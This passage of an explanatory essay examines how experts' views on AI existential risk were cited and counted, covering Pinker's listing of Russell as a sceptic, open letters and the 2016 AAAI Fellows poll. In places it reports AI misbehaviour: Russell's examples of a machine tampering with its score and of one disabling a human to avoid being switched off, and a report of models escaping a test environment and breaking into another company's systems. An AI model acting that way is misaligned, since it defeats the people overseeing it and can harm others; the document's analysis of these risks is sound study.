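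The weak point in the comparison is that engineers know how sodium behaves in water, while in 2020 nobody had a superintelligent machine to examine, so the equivalent of the 20 per cent was a matter of argument. Pinker made roughly this objection. He said that he was "obviously" in favour of testing systems and anticipating their failures, and allowed that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of the AI community. But he thought this was ordinary engineering that sensible designers already did, and he quoted Russell's own remark about bridges in support. He thought that machines that flood towns to control a water level, or give everyone tumours to cure cancer, were too far from any reasonable failure to belong to that work, especially "when they are coupled with the term 'existential'". He ended by saying that his assessment of AI mostly agreed with Russell's, but that he did not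 find the word "existential" helpful in ordinary concerns over safety.

Like Dr Keller, an engineer who wanted far better safeguards for powerful systems but had never thought much about human extinction could be counted on either side.

Russell did not think ordinary engineering was enough. Pinker had written in an earlier essay that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would deal with the serious risks. Russell had replied in *Human Compatible* that such a culture consists of people pointing out possible failures. He wrote that relying on this culture while telling those people to be quiet is like telling witnesses of a hit-and-run not to call an ambulance because somebody will call one. In the conversation he added that testing has limits even for simple devices. Intel ran billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed a fault in the arithmetic circuits.

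He also told Pinker about an exchange on Facebook with LeCun, who led the company's AI research. LeCun had said that there was really no risk, since only a fool would give a powerful system an incorrect objective and release it worldwide. Russell asked whether he meant something like optimising click-through, the rate at which users click on what a site shows them. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped using click-through years ago and, when Russell asked why, said that it was the incorrect objective.

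We have only Russell's account of this, and he presents himself as having won the argument. If his account is accurate, one of the most prominent sceptics in the field was unworried because he believed engineers would never do something that his own company had done.

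## How Russell came to be listed among the sceptics

Pinker cites Russell twice in support of his argument in *Enlightenment Now*. The endnote on expert opinion lists him among the "AI experts who are publicly skeptical" of the existential threat. The main text quotes his remark that civil engineers just talk about "building bridges" and have no special term for bridges that stay up. When the book came out in February 2018, Russell had been warning the public about superhuman AI for nearly four years.

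### What the bridge remark meant

Pinker later said that the remark came from an interview, but did not say which one. The most likely candidate is *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer*, published in *Science* in 2015, though this is not certain. That article is about Russell's fears, and its summary introduces him as a researcher "now speaking up" amid fresh concerns about where AI may lead.

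Another interview from that year, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), shows what Russell was thinking, though it doesn't contain the line. He said AI researchers should aim for systems "provably aligned" with human values. He admitted that the phrase was deliberately provocative, since human values may always remain somewhat mysterious. He also said success in building human-level AI might be the biggest event in human history, and that it needed "a lot more thought than we are doing".

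He then explained how far the field was from proving anything of the kind. The company DeepMind had built a program called DQN that taught itself to play Atari video games by trying to raise the score. Russell thought it would be fairly easy to prove that DQN, as written, could never change that goal, because it could act only inside the game. But a machine with a robot arm could reach the part of the console that produces the score and tamper with it instead of playing well, and proving that it never would is much harder. Programs that rewrite themselves are harder still. Turing showed that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, so if a system could turn itself into any program at all, nobody could guarantee how it would behave. Russell thought real systems might change in more limited ways, but he said researchers didn't yet know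 much about this.

Russell's remark used civil engineering as a model for what AI ought to become. Civil engineers can already calculate whether a bridge will carry its load before anyone drives over it. AI researchers had no equivalent calculation for a powerful machine's goals, and Russell wanted them to treat finding one as part of their ordinary job.

Pinker read the comparison as a description of AI as it stood. Explaining it in 2020, he said that AI that avoids idiotic mistakes "is just AI, it's not AI with extra safeguards". On this reading, AI researchers don't need warnings about safety, just as bridge builders don't need reminders that bridges should stay up.

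The two readings are easy to confuse because both men thought safety belonged in the definition of the work. Suppose a surgeon in the 1860s tells his colleagues that nobody should have to speak of "clean surgery", because clean surgery is just surgery. He says this because most of them don't wash their hands. Someone who quoted him accurately as evidence that surgeons were already careful would reverse his meaning.

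The slogan "It isn't “AI safety” or “AI Ethics,” it's AI" appears on the summary slide of the final lecture in a 2021 AI course at UC Berkeley, Russell's university. The slide first says that the standard way of building AI leads to "loss of human control over increasingly intelligent AI systems", and that provably beneficial AI is possible and desirable. A reader who saw only the slogan might think the lecturer was not worried about AI.

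### Torres's complaint

In 2018, Torres published a long critique of the book's chapter on existential threats. It covers only part of the chapter, going through a few sentences at a time and checking the citations.

Eric Zencey's case is the closest to Russell's. Pinker quoted him as saying that "There is seduction in apocalyptic thinking." According to Torres's *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, Pinker took the line from a Reason magazine article that gave no source for it. Torres traced it to a 1988 essay by Zencey, who told Torres that the quotation was "accurate but taken completely out of context", and that too many people had used it to suggest he didn't believe in an ecological apocalypse.

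Pinker didn't go into such details when he looked back on the book's first year in *Enlightenment Wars*, published in Quillette on 14 January 2019. He said he would resist the temptation to "correct errors, settle scores, or relitigate cases". Twelve days later, Torres opened the Salon article with that essay and took up the endnote about Russell. Torres called the entry a flagrant mistake, "a bit like calling Darwin a creationist", and quoted an email in which Russell said he had seen it and agreed it was "an incorrect characterization".

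That should settle whether the entry was right, since nobody is better placed than Russell to say whether he was a public sceptic. But the short quotation only shows that he agreed the label was wrong, and doesn't include the label he would have chosen. The comparison with Darwin is also too strong. Darwin didn't encourage creationists, whereas Russell did publish reasons for thinking that AI might turn out well, and a hurried reader could have come across those first.

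Some of Pinker's admirers also thought he had got Russell wrong. In *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter called the chapter "an extremely bad interlude in an otherwise excellent book" and wanted someone to send Pinker a shorter, calmer critique, which might start by telling him that he had "drastically misrepresented Stuart Russell". Another offered an innocent explanation: Pinker might have removed the nuance while editing, because writers for a broad audience are under pressure to make strong arguments with few qualifications. This is only a guess, but it would fit Russell's entry, since a bare list of names has no room for qualifications.

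Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk, took a harsher view two days after the Salon article. In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019), he wrote that the chapter was full of bad scholarship, "all of it pointing in the same direction", toward the conclusion that research on existential risk is silly. He had loved two of Pinker's earlier books and considered him an honest and trustworthy scholar, but changed his mind partly because of a panel discussion in Brussels in October 2017. By his account, he explained there why a machine might seek power as a means to some other goal, and minutes later Pinker made the mistake the explanation was meant to prevent.

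Häggström was not a neutral judge. He disclosed that Torres had been a guest on a research programme he helped organise, and that the two had written a paper together. His post doesn't discuss the Russell entry, but it does raise the fair question of whether that mistake was an accident or part of a pattern.

The Russell entry helped Pinker's case, and so, on Torres's reading, did the use of Zencey. If Pinker were merely careless, some of his mistakes should have helped his opponents. But Torres was looking for places where Pinker had treated the other side unfairly, and a search of that kind tends to miss mistakes that helped them. Some of Torres's smaller finds helped neither side, such as Pinker's description of Zencey, a political economist, as an engineer. Showing a pattern would require checking every name and quotation in the chapter, including those Torres had no reason to doubt.

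### Pinker's reply

Pinker answered in an email to Jerry Coyne, who posted it on his blog. Coyne thought that most of the alleged errors were complaints about quotations, and that Pinker and Torres had "differences of opinion" about AI. Much of their quarrel was over opinion, but the claim that Russell was publicly sceptical was a factual one, and its truth didn't depend on how dangerous AI turned out to be.

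Pinker defended the entry in the email, which Why Evolution Is True printed with his permission. He acknowledged that Russell worried about poorly designed AI systems. But he pointed out that Russell had also written, in an article Pinker didn't name, that "there are reasons for optimism", and had listed five ways people would manage the risks. To Pinker these looked like reasons why the apocalyptic fears "were ill-conceived in the first place".

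He had a point about the optimism, because Russell gave two reasons for it in the Quanta interview. The first was that companies have a huge commercial incentive to get human values right, since a household robot that found the fridge empty and cooked the cat for dinner would frighten customers away from all such robots. The second was that machines could learn those values from the vast record of human behaviour in books, films and web pages, including "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why".

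In the same interview, though, Russell wondered whether values good enough for today's machines would still be good enough as the machines became more intelligent, and said he didn't know. He was describing ways people might solve the problem, and Pinker took them as signs that there had never been much of a problem. Pinker was entitled to that conclusion, but it was not Russell's, and suggesting solutions to a problem does not make someone publicly sceptical of it.

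Pinker's email also undermines the entry it defends. Right after citing the reasons for optimism, he complained that Russell "uses a two-step common among AI-fear-sowers", who imagine an outlandish technology without safeguards and then announce that it needs them. It is hard to see how Russell could be a public sceptic about the threat and also use the methods of people who spread fear of it.

Pinker separately defended his quotations from Zencey and from a New York Times book review as "apt sayings, not empirical summaries or even attributions of positions". He wrote that he could have paraphrased them without crediting the authors. This defence works fairly well for Zencey, whom Pinker had quoted only as saying that apocalyptic thinking is seductive. Zencey had acknowledged as much in their correspondence, while adding "that doesn't make it wrong".

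Pinker didn't apply the defence to the bridge remark, but it would justify much of his use of it. Civil engineers do just call it "building bridges", whoever points this out, and a writer may borrow a comparison from someone who disagrees with him. The sentence would still have made sense without Russell's name. But the name added some force by making readers think a leading AI researcher was vouching for the safety of AI, and the defence doesn't justify giving that impression.

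It can't cover the endnote, because Russell's name there isn't attached to a saying. The entry is only his name under a description of a belief, so all it does is attribute that position to him.

Pinker mentioned one correction to the book. Torres had told him that he had used the American spelling "Center" in the name of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Pinker had thanked Torres and fixed it in the next printing. He did not mention changing Russell's entry. He was still defending it in January 2019, so he had presumably left it alone until then. It is uncertain whether any later printing dropped Russell's name.

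### The quotation again in 2020

Seventeen months later, in a June 2020 conversation for the Future of Life Institute, Pinker repeated the bridge remark to Russell himself. While making his usual case against machines with a single goal, he said that Russell had "made the point well" in an interview, and added that avoiding idiotic mistakes is "what intelligence consists of".

Russell objected to how Pinker used the word "intelligent", not to the quotation. He thought Pinker was using the word to mean "behaves as we would wish". "Of course, if you define intelligence that way, then there isn't an issue," he said. The question was how anyone could create a machine that behaves that way. In terms of the bridge remark, a collapsed bridge may not deserve to be called a bridge, but knowing that doesn't help anyone build one that stands.

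Later in the conversation, Pinker returned to "Stuart's point about building bridges that don't fall down" and equated it with the ordinary testing he trusted engineers to do. Russell thought a safe machine would need goals that ranked possible futures very nearly as people would. "We literally do not have a clue how to do that," he said. He did not expect the problem to be easy, and thought researchers could solve it only by leaving the framework they had used for seventy years.

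Russell was nevertheless fairly cheerful about the future. He compared himself and Pinker to people who both expect sun tomorrow but "disagree on how to make sure that it's sunny". He even agreed with Pinker that some fears of people who worry about existential risk were unphysical. One was that a machine could predict what a person will say at a given millisecond a hundred years from now, which he called complete nonsense.

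These answers make it hard to sort researchers into "worried" and "sceptical". If the test is whether a person expects AI to destroy humanity, Russell belongs with Pinker, and the endnote starts to look defensible. But the two men disagree about whether the field already knows how to keep powerful machines under control, so a test based on that question would put them on opposite sides.

Listing Russell among the worried experts without comment could also mislead readers. To report his opinion accurately, a list would need to give at least his forecast and, separately, how hard he thought the problem was.

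## Lists of names and signed letters as evidence

### Two lists of researchers

In May 2015 Ramez Naam published *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The post quotes four researchers and then gives Naam's own opinion. Naam acknowledged that he had managed AI researchers but was not one himself.

The four remarks are about different things. Etzioni argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with autonomy, and that a smart computer need not have a will of its own. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called it unrealistic to expect computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us", though he worried about trading algorithms crashing the economy. LeCun complained that most people who asked whether a superintelligent AI might remove its own safeguards were not AI researchers. Ng came closest to describing the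 field's opinion when he said that most of the people he talked to didn't think they were on a path to "sentience and consciousness". But a machine can pursue a badly chosen objective without being conscious, so Russell could have agreed with Ng and been just as worried.

Scott Alexander answered Naam on Slate Star Codex within weeks, accusing him of quoting the same few people as every other article of this kind. He listed ten living researchers of his own, plus Turing and Good. To qualify, a researcher had to work on AI and be either a full professor at a good university with many highly cited papers or a well-respected scientist at a big company. They also had to have said firmly, and more than once, that the singularity was near "and/or" that superintelligent AI was extremely risky. The singularity is the supposed point at which machines start improving themselves and surpass people.

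Several of the ten were worried. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, thought machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves, and called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training a machine by reward), said that human-level AIs "will not be under our control". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that.

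Others made the list because its criterion used "and/or". Hans Moravec, a roboticist formerly at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. His views are good evidence that an eminent roboticist expected superhuman machines, but no evidence that he feared them. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who built some of the most advanced neural networks of the time, said only that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable" when a Reddit user asked about them.

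McAllester, one of the worried researchers, supported the sceptics' picture of the field when he wrote, "Most computer science academics dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence." Russell, however, had found that senior people who had never shown any concern in public were "privately thinking" that the issue was very serious. Neither man gave a count, but if Russell was right, a list built from public statements would miss these people.

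Alexander's ten names refute the claim that no real expert was worried, and Naam's four refute the claim that all of them were. But a list can only prove that some eminent people hold a view. To learn how common the view is, a reader also needs to know how many people could have been on the list. In a field of 5,000 researchers, a diligent blogger could find ten eminent worriers whether 50 or 4,950 were worried, and the two lists might look identical.

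MIRI came closer to a fair sample with its selection from that year's Edge essays, because it chose the authors by profession. Brooks wrote there that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded". Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion", and wanted to limit the resources a machine could give to the machines it designed. Norvig thought Good's argument overvalued intelligence "as a monolithic superpower". Some of the others wrote about different subjects, such as how much a company can infer about a person from a few online "likes". But Edge had picked the contributors, and four of the authors on MIRI's list of 32 essays were MIRI advisers or staff.

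### How far the two camps agreed

Alexander feared that his list would make the field look split between believers and sceptics. He thought the two camps disagreed mainly about when to start preparing. He pointed to LeCun, who had said that even if an AI uprising was "very unlikely and very far in the future", people still needed to think about it and design precautions. Horvitz, whom newspapers often quoted as a voice of calm, had told an American radio interviewer that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, drew the same lesson from Alexander's post. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) wrote that people in the field shared a dislike of hype and were in favour of studying the possible dangers.

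This agreement covers a modest amount of research but not the size of the danger, where LeCun's "very unlikely" is far from Sutton's prediction that people would lose control. Alexander himself saw less evidence than he would have liked that most AI researchers with opinions understood why the work might have to start early. His own reason was that machines might improve too quickly for anyone to react.

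### What the signers of 2015 and 2017 agreed to

People had already been signing a statement of this modest agreement for four months when the two lists appeared. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reports more than 70 signers on 11 January. The total eventually reached 11,251, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signers included Russell, Bostrom, Musk and Hawking, as well as LeCun and Etzioni, who made up half of Naam's list.

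The words "extinction", "existential" and "superintelligence" don't appear in the letter. The signers called for research on how to gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", a goal that probably every AI researcher shares.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the document attached to the letter, goes further than the letter. It quotes the founding plan of AI100, which raised the concern that people might lose control to superintelligences and that "such powerful systems would threaten humanity", followed by the question "Are such dystopic outcomes possible?" So the passage closest to existential risk presents it as a question for research. The document also quotes a panel that AAAI convened in 2008 and 2009, whose members reported "overall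 skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but still wanted more research.

They also did not state a probability of disaster or ask anyone to accept one. They argued that if there was a "nonnegligible" chance that somebody would build machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, a modest investment in making them safe was worthwhile, just as home insurance is, although most houses never burn down.

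Etzioni could therefore sign the letter without changing his mind. In a 1994 paper, he and Daniel Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, had written that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". Russell and his co-authors cited that paper in support of their agenda, and Weld also signed the letter.

The number of signatures is also weak evidence of expert opinion. When *AI Magazine* printed the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), that winter, the editor noted that nearly 7,000 people had signed. Many were AAAI Fellows, but the signers also included artists, filmmakers, students and health-care professionals. The Future of Life Institute checks signatures by email, filters out duplicates and has its staff review the names. These checks make it likely that the signers are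 real people, but they don't show how many are AI researchers.

Principle 21 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference in California that January, is that risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", call for planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in ten million, the expected number of deaths is 750, counting only the 7.5 billion people alive in 2017. That sceptic could sincerely sign principle 21 and still argue that road safety deserves far more money.

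Principle 19 begins "There being no consensus" and warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Weld signed the principles and agreed with this one, but told the institute that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon, which he called "a distraction" from nearer problems. He was much more worried about job loss than about Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an online guide, notes that LeCun also signed.

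The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that the organisers surveyed everyone at the conference and kept only principles that at least 90 per cent supported, so that figure does have a denominator. But the organisers had also chosen whom to invite, and a different hundred people might have supported a different list. Bill Hibbard, who writes about AI safety and had attended the institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, was not among the guests. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means of Advanced AI Systems*, he wrote that he or either of two colleagues would have argued for a strong principle on transparency if they had been there.

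According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed the principles online. Researchers therefore made up about 31 per cent of these signers, but the share of all AI and robotics researchers who signed depends on how many there were. If there were 20,000 worldwide, about 9 per cent signed, and if there were 100,000, fewer than 2 per cent did.

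### The argument on Facebook in 2019

LeCun, Russell and Bengio had all signed the 2015 letter. In September 2019 they argued on Facebook about whether AI systems would seek power, and the argument revealed much about their views that could not be inferred from their signatures.

LeCun started the exchange by posting an article he had written for *Scientific American* with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They repeated LeCun's argument that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate, "any more than horns do". A commenter objected that power and survival are useful for almost any goal, so a machine might seek them without such a drive.

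Russell backed the commenter with a small mathematical example. A machine gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the machine has a button that switches off the human. The coffee is worth 1 point, and the chance of the human intervening is *p*. The machine can expect 1 − *p* points if it leaves the human alone and 1 point if it presses the button first. The best plan therefore includes pressing the button whenever *p* is above zero, even if the machine has no hatred or survival instinct.

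Zador answered that attacking people is risky because they fight back. In the terms of Russell's example, if retaliation stops the machine with probability *r*, pressing the button earns 1 − *r*, which is the better plan only when *r* is smaller than *p*. Zador thought killing people would almost never be the best strategy. Russell replied that he had simply stated what was optimal in the example as he had defined it.

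LeCun accepted the logic but thought it applied only in a fantasy world, where people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give it such an objective with no safeguards. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people. He argued that engineers would add terms to the objective to rule out bad behaviour, and would correct it when new problems appeared. If that failed, he thought a second machine built solely to stop the first would win, because specialised machines beat general ones.

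Russell answered that engineers were already building machines whose objectives didn't match human values. The standard method relied on giving a machine a fixed objective, and he saw no hope of working out the correct one in advance.

This was probably the exchange that Russell described to Pinker in 2020. If so, LeCun conceded less than Russell's account suggests. LeCun did write that Facebook had stopped maximising click-throughs several years earlier. But he raised the example himself, to show that a company can change an objective when it causes harm, and he called the episode "unremarkable". Russell, not LeCun, concluded from it that Facebook had used the wrong objective.

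Bengio tried to find out where they differed. He thought everything came down to whether people could solve the value alignment problem, and he wasn't sure they could. He guessed that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving it, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes were existential. Zador agreed with much of Bengio's summary and said that value alignment was important and unsolved.

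LeCun also agreed that designing good objectives is hard. He denied that the risk of building an existential threat by accident was high, and said that because they lacked even the beginnings of a design for such a machine, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Bengio thought it was not too early to start. He was also afraid that some person or company would misuse a powerful AI out of greed, which could happen well before anyone built a superintelligence.

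Alexander had been right that the camps shared some ground, since nobody in the thread opposed research on safe objectives. But these four leading researchers understood one another's arguments and still disagreed about the danger. Calling them a consensus in either direction would be misleading, and their views don't show how the rest of the field would have divided.

### The extinction statement of 2023

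On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which LeCun could not sign so easily. The statement's single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted it to become common knowledge that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously.

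Russell and Bengio signed, but DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that LeCun did not. Earlier texts had listed all three together. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did Horvitz and Norvig, who had both sounded fairly sceptical in 2015. The two may have changed their minds since, or they may have thought all along that a small chance of extinction deserved attention.

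The first name on the list was Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton had signed the 2015 letter, but his opinion had since changed. When he left Google at the start of May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so.

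Bengio moved more gradually. In 2015 LeCun cited him for the view that there was "quite a bit of time". At Asilomar, Bengio stressed the danger of people using AI irresponsibly or for personal gain. In the 2019 argument he still said that superhuman machines were "not for tomorrow", although he wanted research on controlling them. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May he signed the extinction statement.

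These changes are a reason not to use the 2023 signatures as evidence of what researchers believed in 2018. Hinton would have given a pollster his earlier opinion that year, when Pinker's book came out. The statement does show that by 2023 nobody could attribute concern about extinction to ignorance of the technology, since Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, had signed it.

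A list of signatories doesn't show what share of researchers agreed with them. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers said that they had verified each signature by email or personal contact, and that leaders from Meta had not signed. They didn't say how many people they had asked or how many had refused. A refusal would be hard to interpret anyway, since a researcher might refuse because she wanted the money spent on self-driving cars.

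### Statements by AI company staff

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, was more demanding. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The institute has counted 134,015 signatures. Anyone could sign, so the total mainly measures public support.

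In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies warned of "a real risk" that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. More than 1,200 employees had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026), and Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

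Nine years after David Kenny of IBM reassured Congress about AI in 2017, many of the people building the most advanced systems signed a request for help in case they needed to slow down. Their signatures are strong evidence against the idea that close knowledge of AI makes people calm about it. But the systems they knew were far more capable than the ones Kenny knew, so they may have been calm themselves in 2017.

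The wording again allowed people with different beliefs to sign. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected comments from the signers in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. One OpenAI employee wrote of a "deadly race" that people would have to slow down to survive. Another wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". A third didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had kept the wording vague on purpose, and he approved because a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

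This time somebody did look for a denominator. Mowshowitz quoted a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signers at three companies with the number of employees listed on the networking site LinkedIn:

| Company | Employees | Signers | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

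The figures are rough. Both the employees and the signers include many people who do no research. A saved copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a recruiter, a salesman and 267 anonymous signers. Mowshowitz thought that the organisers had concentrated on senior staff, and that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known people had signed.

Even an exact count of signatures would give only the minimum level of support. If everyone who signed meant it, at least 4.2 per cent of the staff agreed with the letter, but the true share could be as high as 100 per cent. An employee might not have signed because she disagreed with the letter, because she agreed but was afraid of annoying her manager, or because she never heard about it.

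## The 2016 poll of AAAI Fellows

In 2016 Oren Etzioni put one question to a known number of senior researchers and published how they answered. This avoided a problem with signed letters, which can't show how many people refused to sign. Pinker's claim about "most experts" needed a count roughly like Etzioni's.

### The question and the answers

In March 2016, according to AI Impacts, AAAI sent Etzioni's question to 193 of its Fellows, who could answer anonymously. AAAI names Fellows for significant, sustained contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. Etzioni was a Fellow himself, according to *Oren Etzioni*, a page from his institute, AI2.

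He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, including the part about "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills", and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" The Fellows could choose "in the next 10 years", "in the next 10-25 years", "in more than 25 years" or "never".

Eighty Fellows replied, a response rate of 41 per cent. Nobody expected superintelligence within 10 years. Six (7.5 per cent) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 per cent) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25 per cent) chose never. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017), those who replied included Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig and Ed Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s.

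Etzioni had a reasonable motive for running another poll, this time of senior AI researchers in general. Bostrom's book relied partly on his own survey, which *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes in full. The survey went to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. Of these, 72 had attended conferences on AGI, and only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. People who choose to work on AGI probably expect it sooner than their colleagues do.

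### How distant dates became "no threat"

Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had not asked the Fellows about any threat. He combined the 67.5 per cent who expected superintelligence in more than 25 years with the 25 per cent who said never, for a total of 92.5 per cent, or 74 of the 80 respondents. He described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that these 74 did not see superintelligence as a danger.

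Editors often write headlines, and by November 2019 the magazine's page had a milder one, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". It was still a claim about danger, although the poll was only about dates.

The inference works fairly well for the 20 Fellows who answered "never", but not for the 54 who answered "more than 25 years". Suppose one of them expected superintelligence in 2060 and thought it had a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone, while another expected it in 2400 and thought it would be harmless. Both would have given the same answer. The six who expected it soonest may have looked forward to it, as Hans Moravec did, rather than worried about it.

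The answer "more than 25 years" also covers a wide range of dates. One Fellow commented, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never," as reprinted in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*. Carmichael (2016) reports in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* that many of the Fellows would have chosen "several centuries" had it been an option. This supports Etzioni's case, because a danger several centuries away is much less urgent than one due in 2045. But nobody published a count of these Fellows, and Russell chose the same answer even though his own estimate was about eighty years.

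Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, also thought the question was ambiguous, because "When do you think we will achieve" could mean the year by which success is more likely than not or the year by which it is nearly certain. In January and February 2017 he surveyed 200 authors at two leading AI conferences, asking instead when there would be a 10 per cent, a 50 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence. He defined this, as Müller and Bostrom had, as a computer that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median answers were 2035, 2061 and 2109.

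A researcher who held those three opinions would probably have said "more than 25 years" if asked for a single answer about human-level AI, even though she thought there was a one in ten chance of it within 18 years. Her dates for superintelligence might well be later, but the same problem would arise. Fellows could give only one answer to Etzioni's question, so they could not report a small chance of an early arrival, and people usually take precautions because of small chances.

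### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine in November 2016. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", which placed him among the experts who, according to the headline, did not think superintelligent AI was a threat. He and Dafoe wrote that Etzioni had "completely misconstrued" this answer.

They also argued that Etzioni was attacking a claim Bostrom had never made. Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument" of *Superintelligence* that a big breakthrough was close. He thought the median dates in his own survey gave too little weight to late arrival, so by Etzioni's reasoning he would have counted as unworried too.

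They also did not accept that the two surveys conflicted, and Müller and Bostrom's figures support them. The 29 most-cited researchers gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, and a median probability of 50 per cent that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of its arrival. Someone with those expectations in 2016 would have answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, as most of the Fellows did.

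Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni could have drawn the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable" from the same results. The figure is right, since 60 of the 80 Fellows gave a date of some kind. "Inevitable" is too strong, because a person can expect something to happen without thinking that it must. They presumably meant this as a parody, but it has the same fault as the headline they were mocking.

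For evidence about danger they turned to Bostrom's survey, in which he had asked about it. More than half of the most-cited researchers who replied, they wrote, gave at least a 15 per cent chance that the effect of human-level machines would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". This is better evidence than Etzioni's on the point in dispute, but it is thin. Only 29 people in that group replied, so "more than half" could be as few as 15. Their response rate, 29 per cent, was lower than Etzioni's. The figure also combines two answers, so it could include someone who gave a 14 per cent chance of a bad outcome and only a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe.

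Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had graciously accepted a private apology. He defended the article for contributing "unique data", agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and acknowledged that they still differed on many details. But he didn't address their main complaint by explaining why a Fellow who expected superintelligence after 2041 should count as unworried.

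### Etzioni's case for worrying about other things

Etzioni had a better argument, that people should spend their time on nearer problems. He already held this opinion at about the time the Fellows were answering the poll, when he told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that the existential risk was "way overblown", less likely than a deadly asteroid and "hundreds of years in the future". He thought the effect of automation on jobs was a real concern that needed immediate study.

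In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, published that October, he said it was "absolutely" possible that AI could spell doom for the human race over a thousand years or an indefinite future, but he didn't want that discussion to distract people from jobs and weapons. This is a claim about priority, and a person can accept it while agreeing with Russell that the danger is real.

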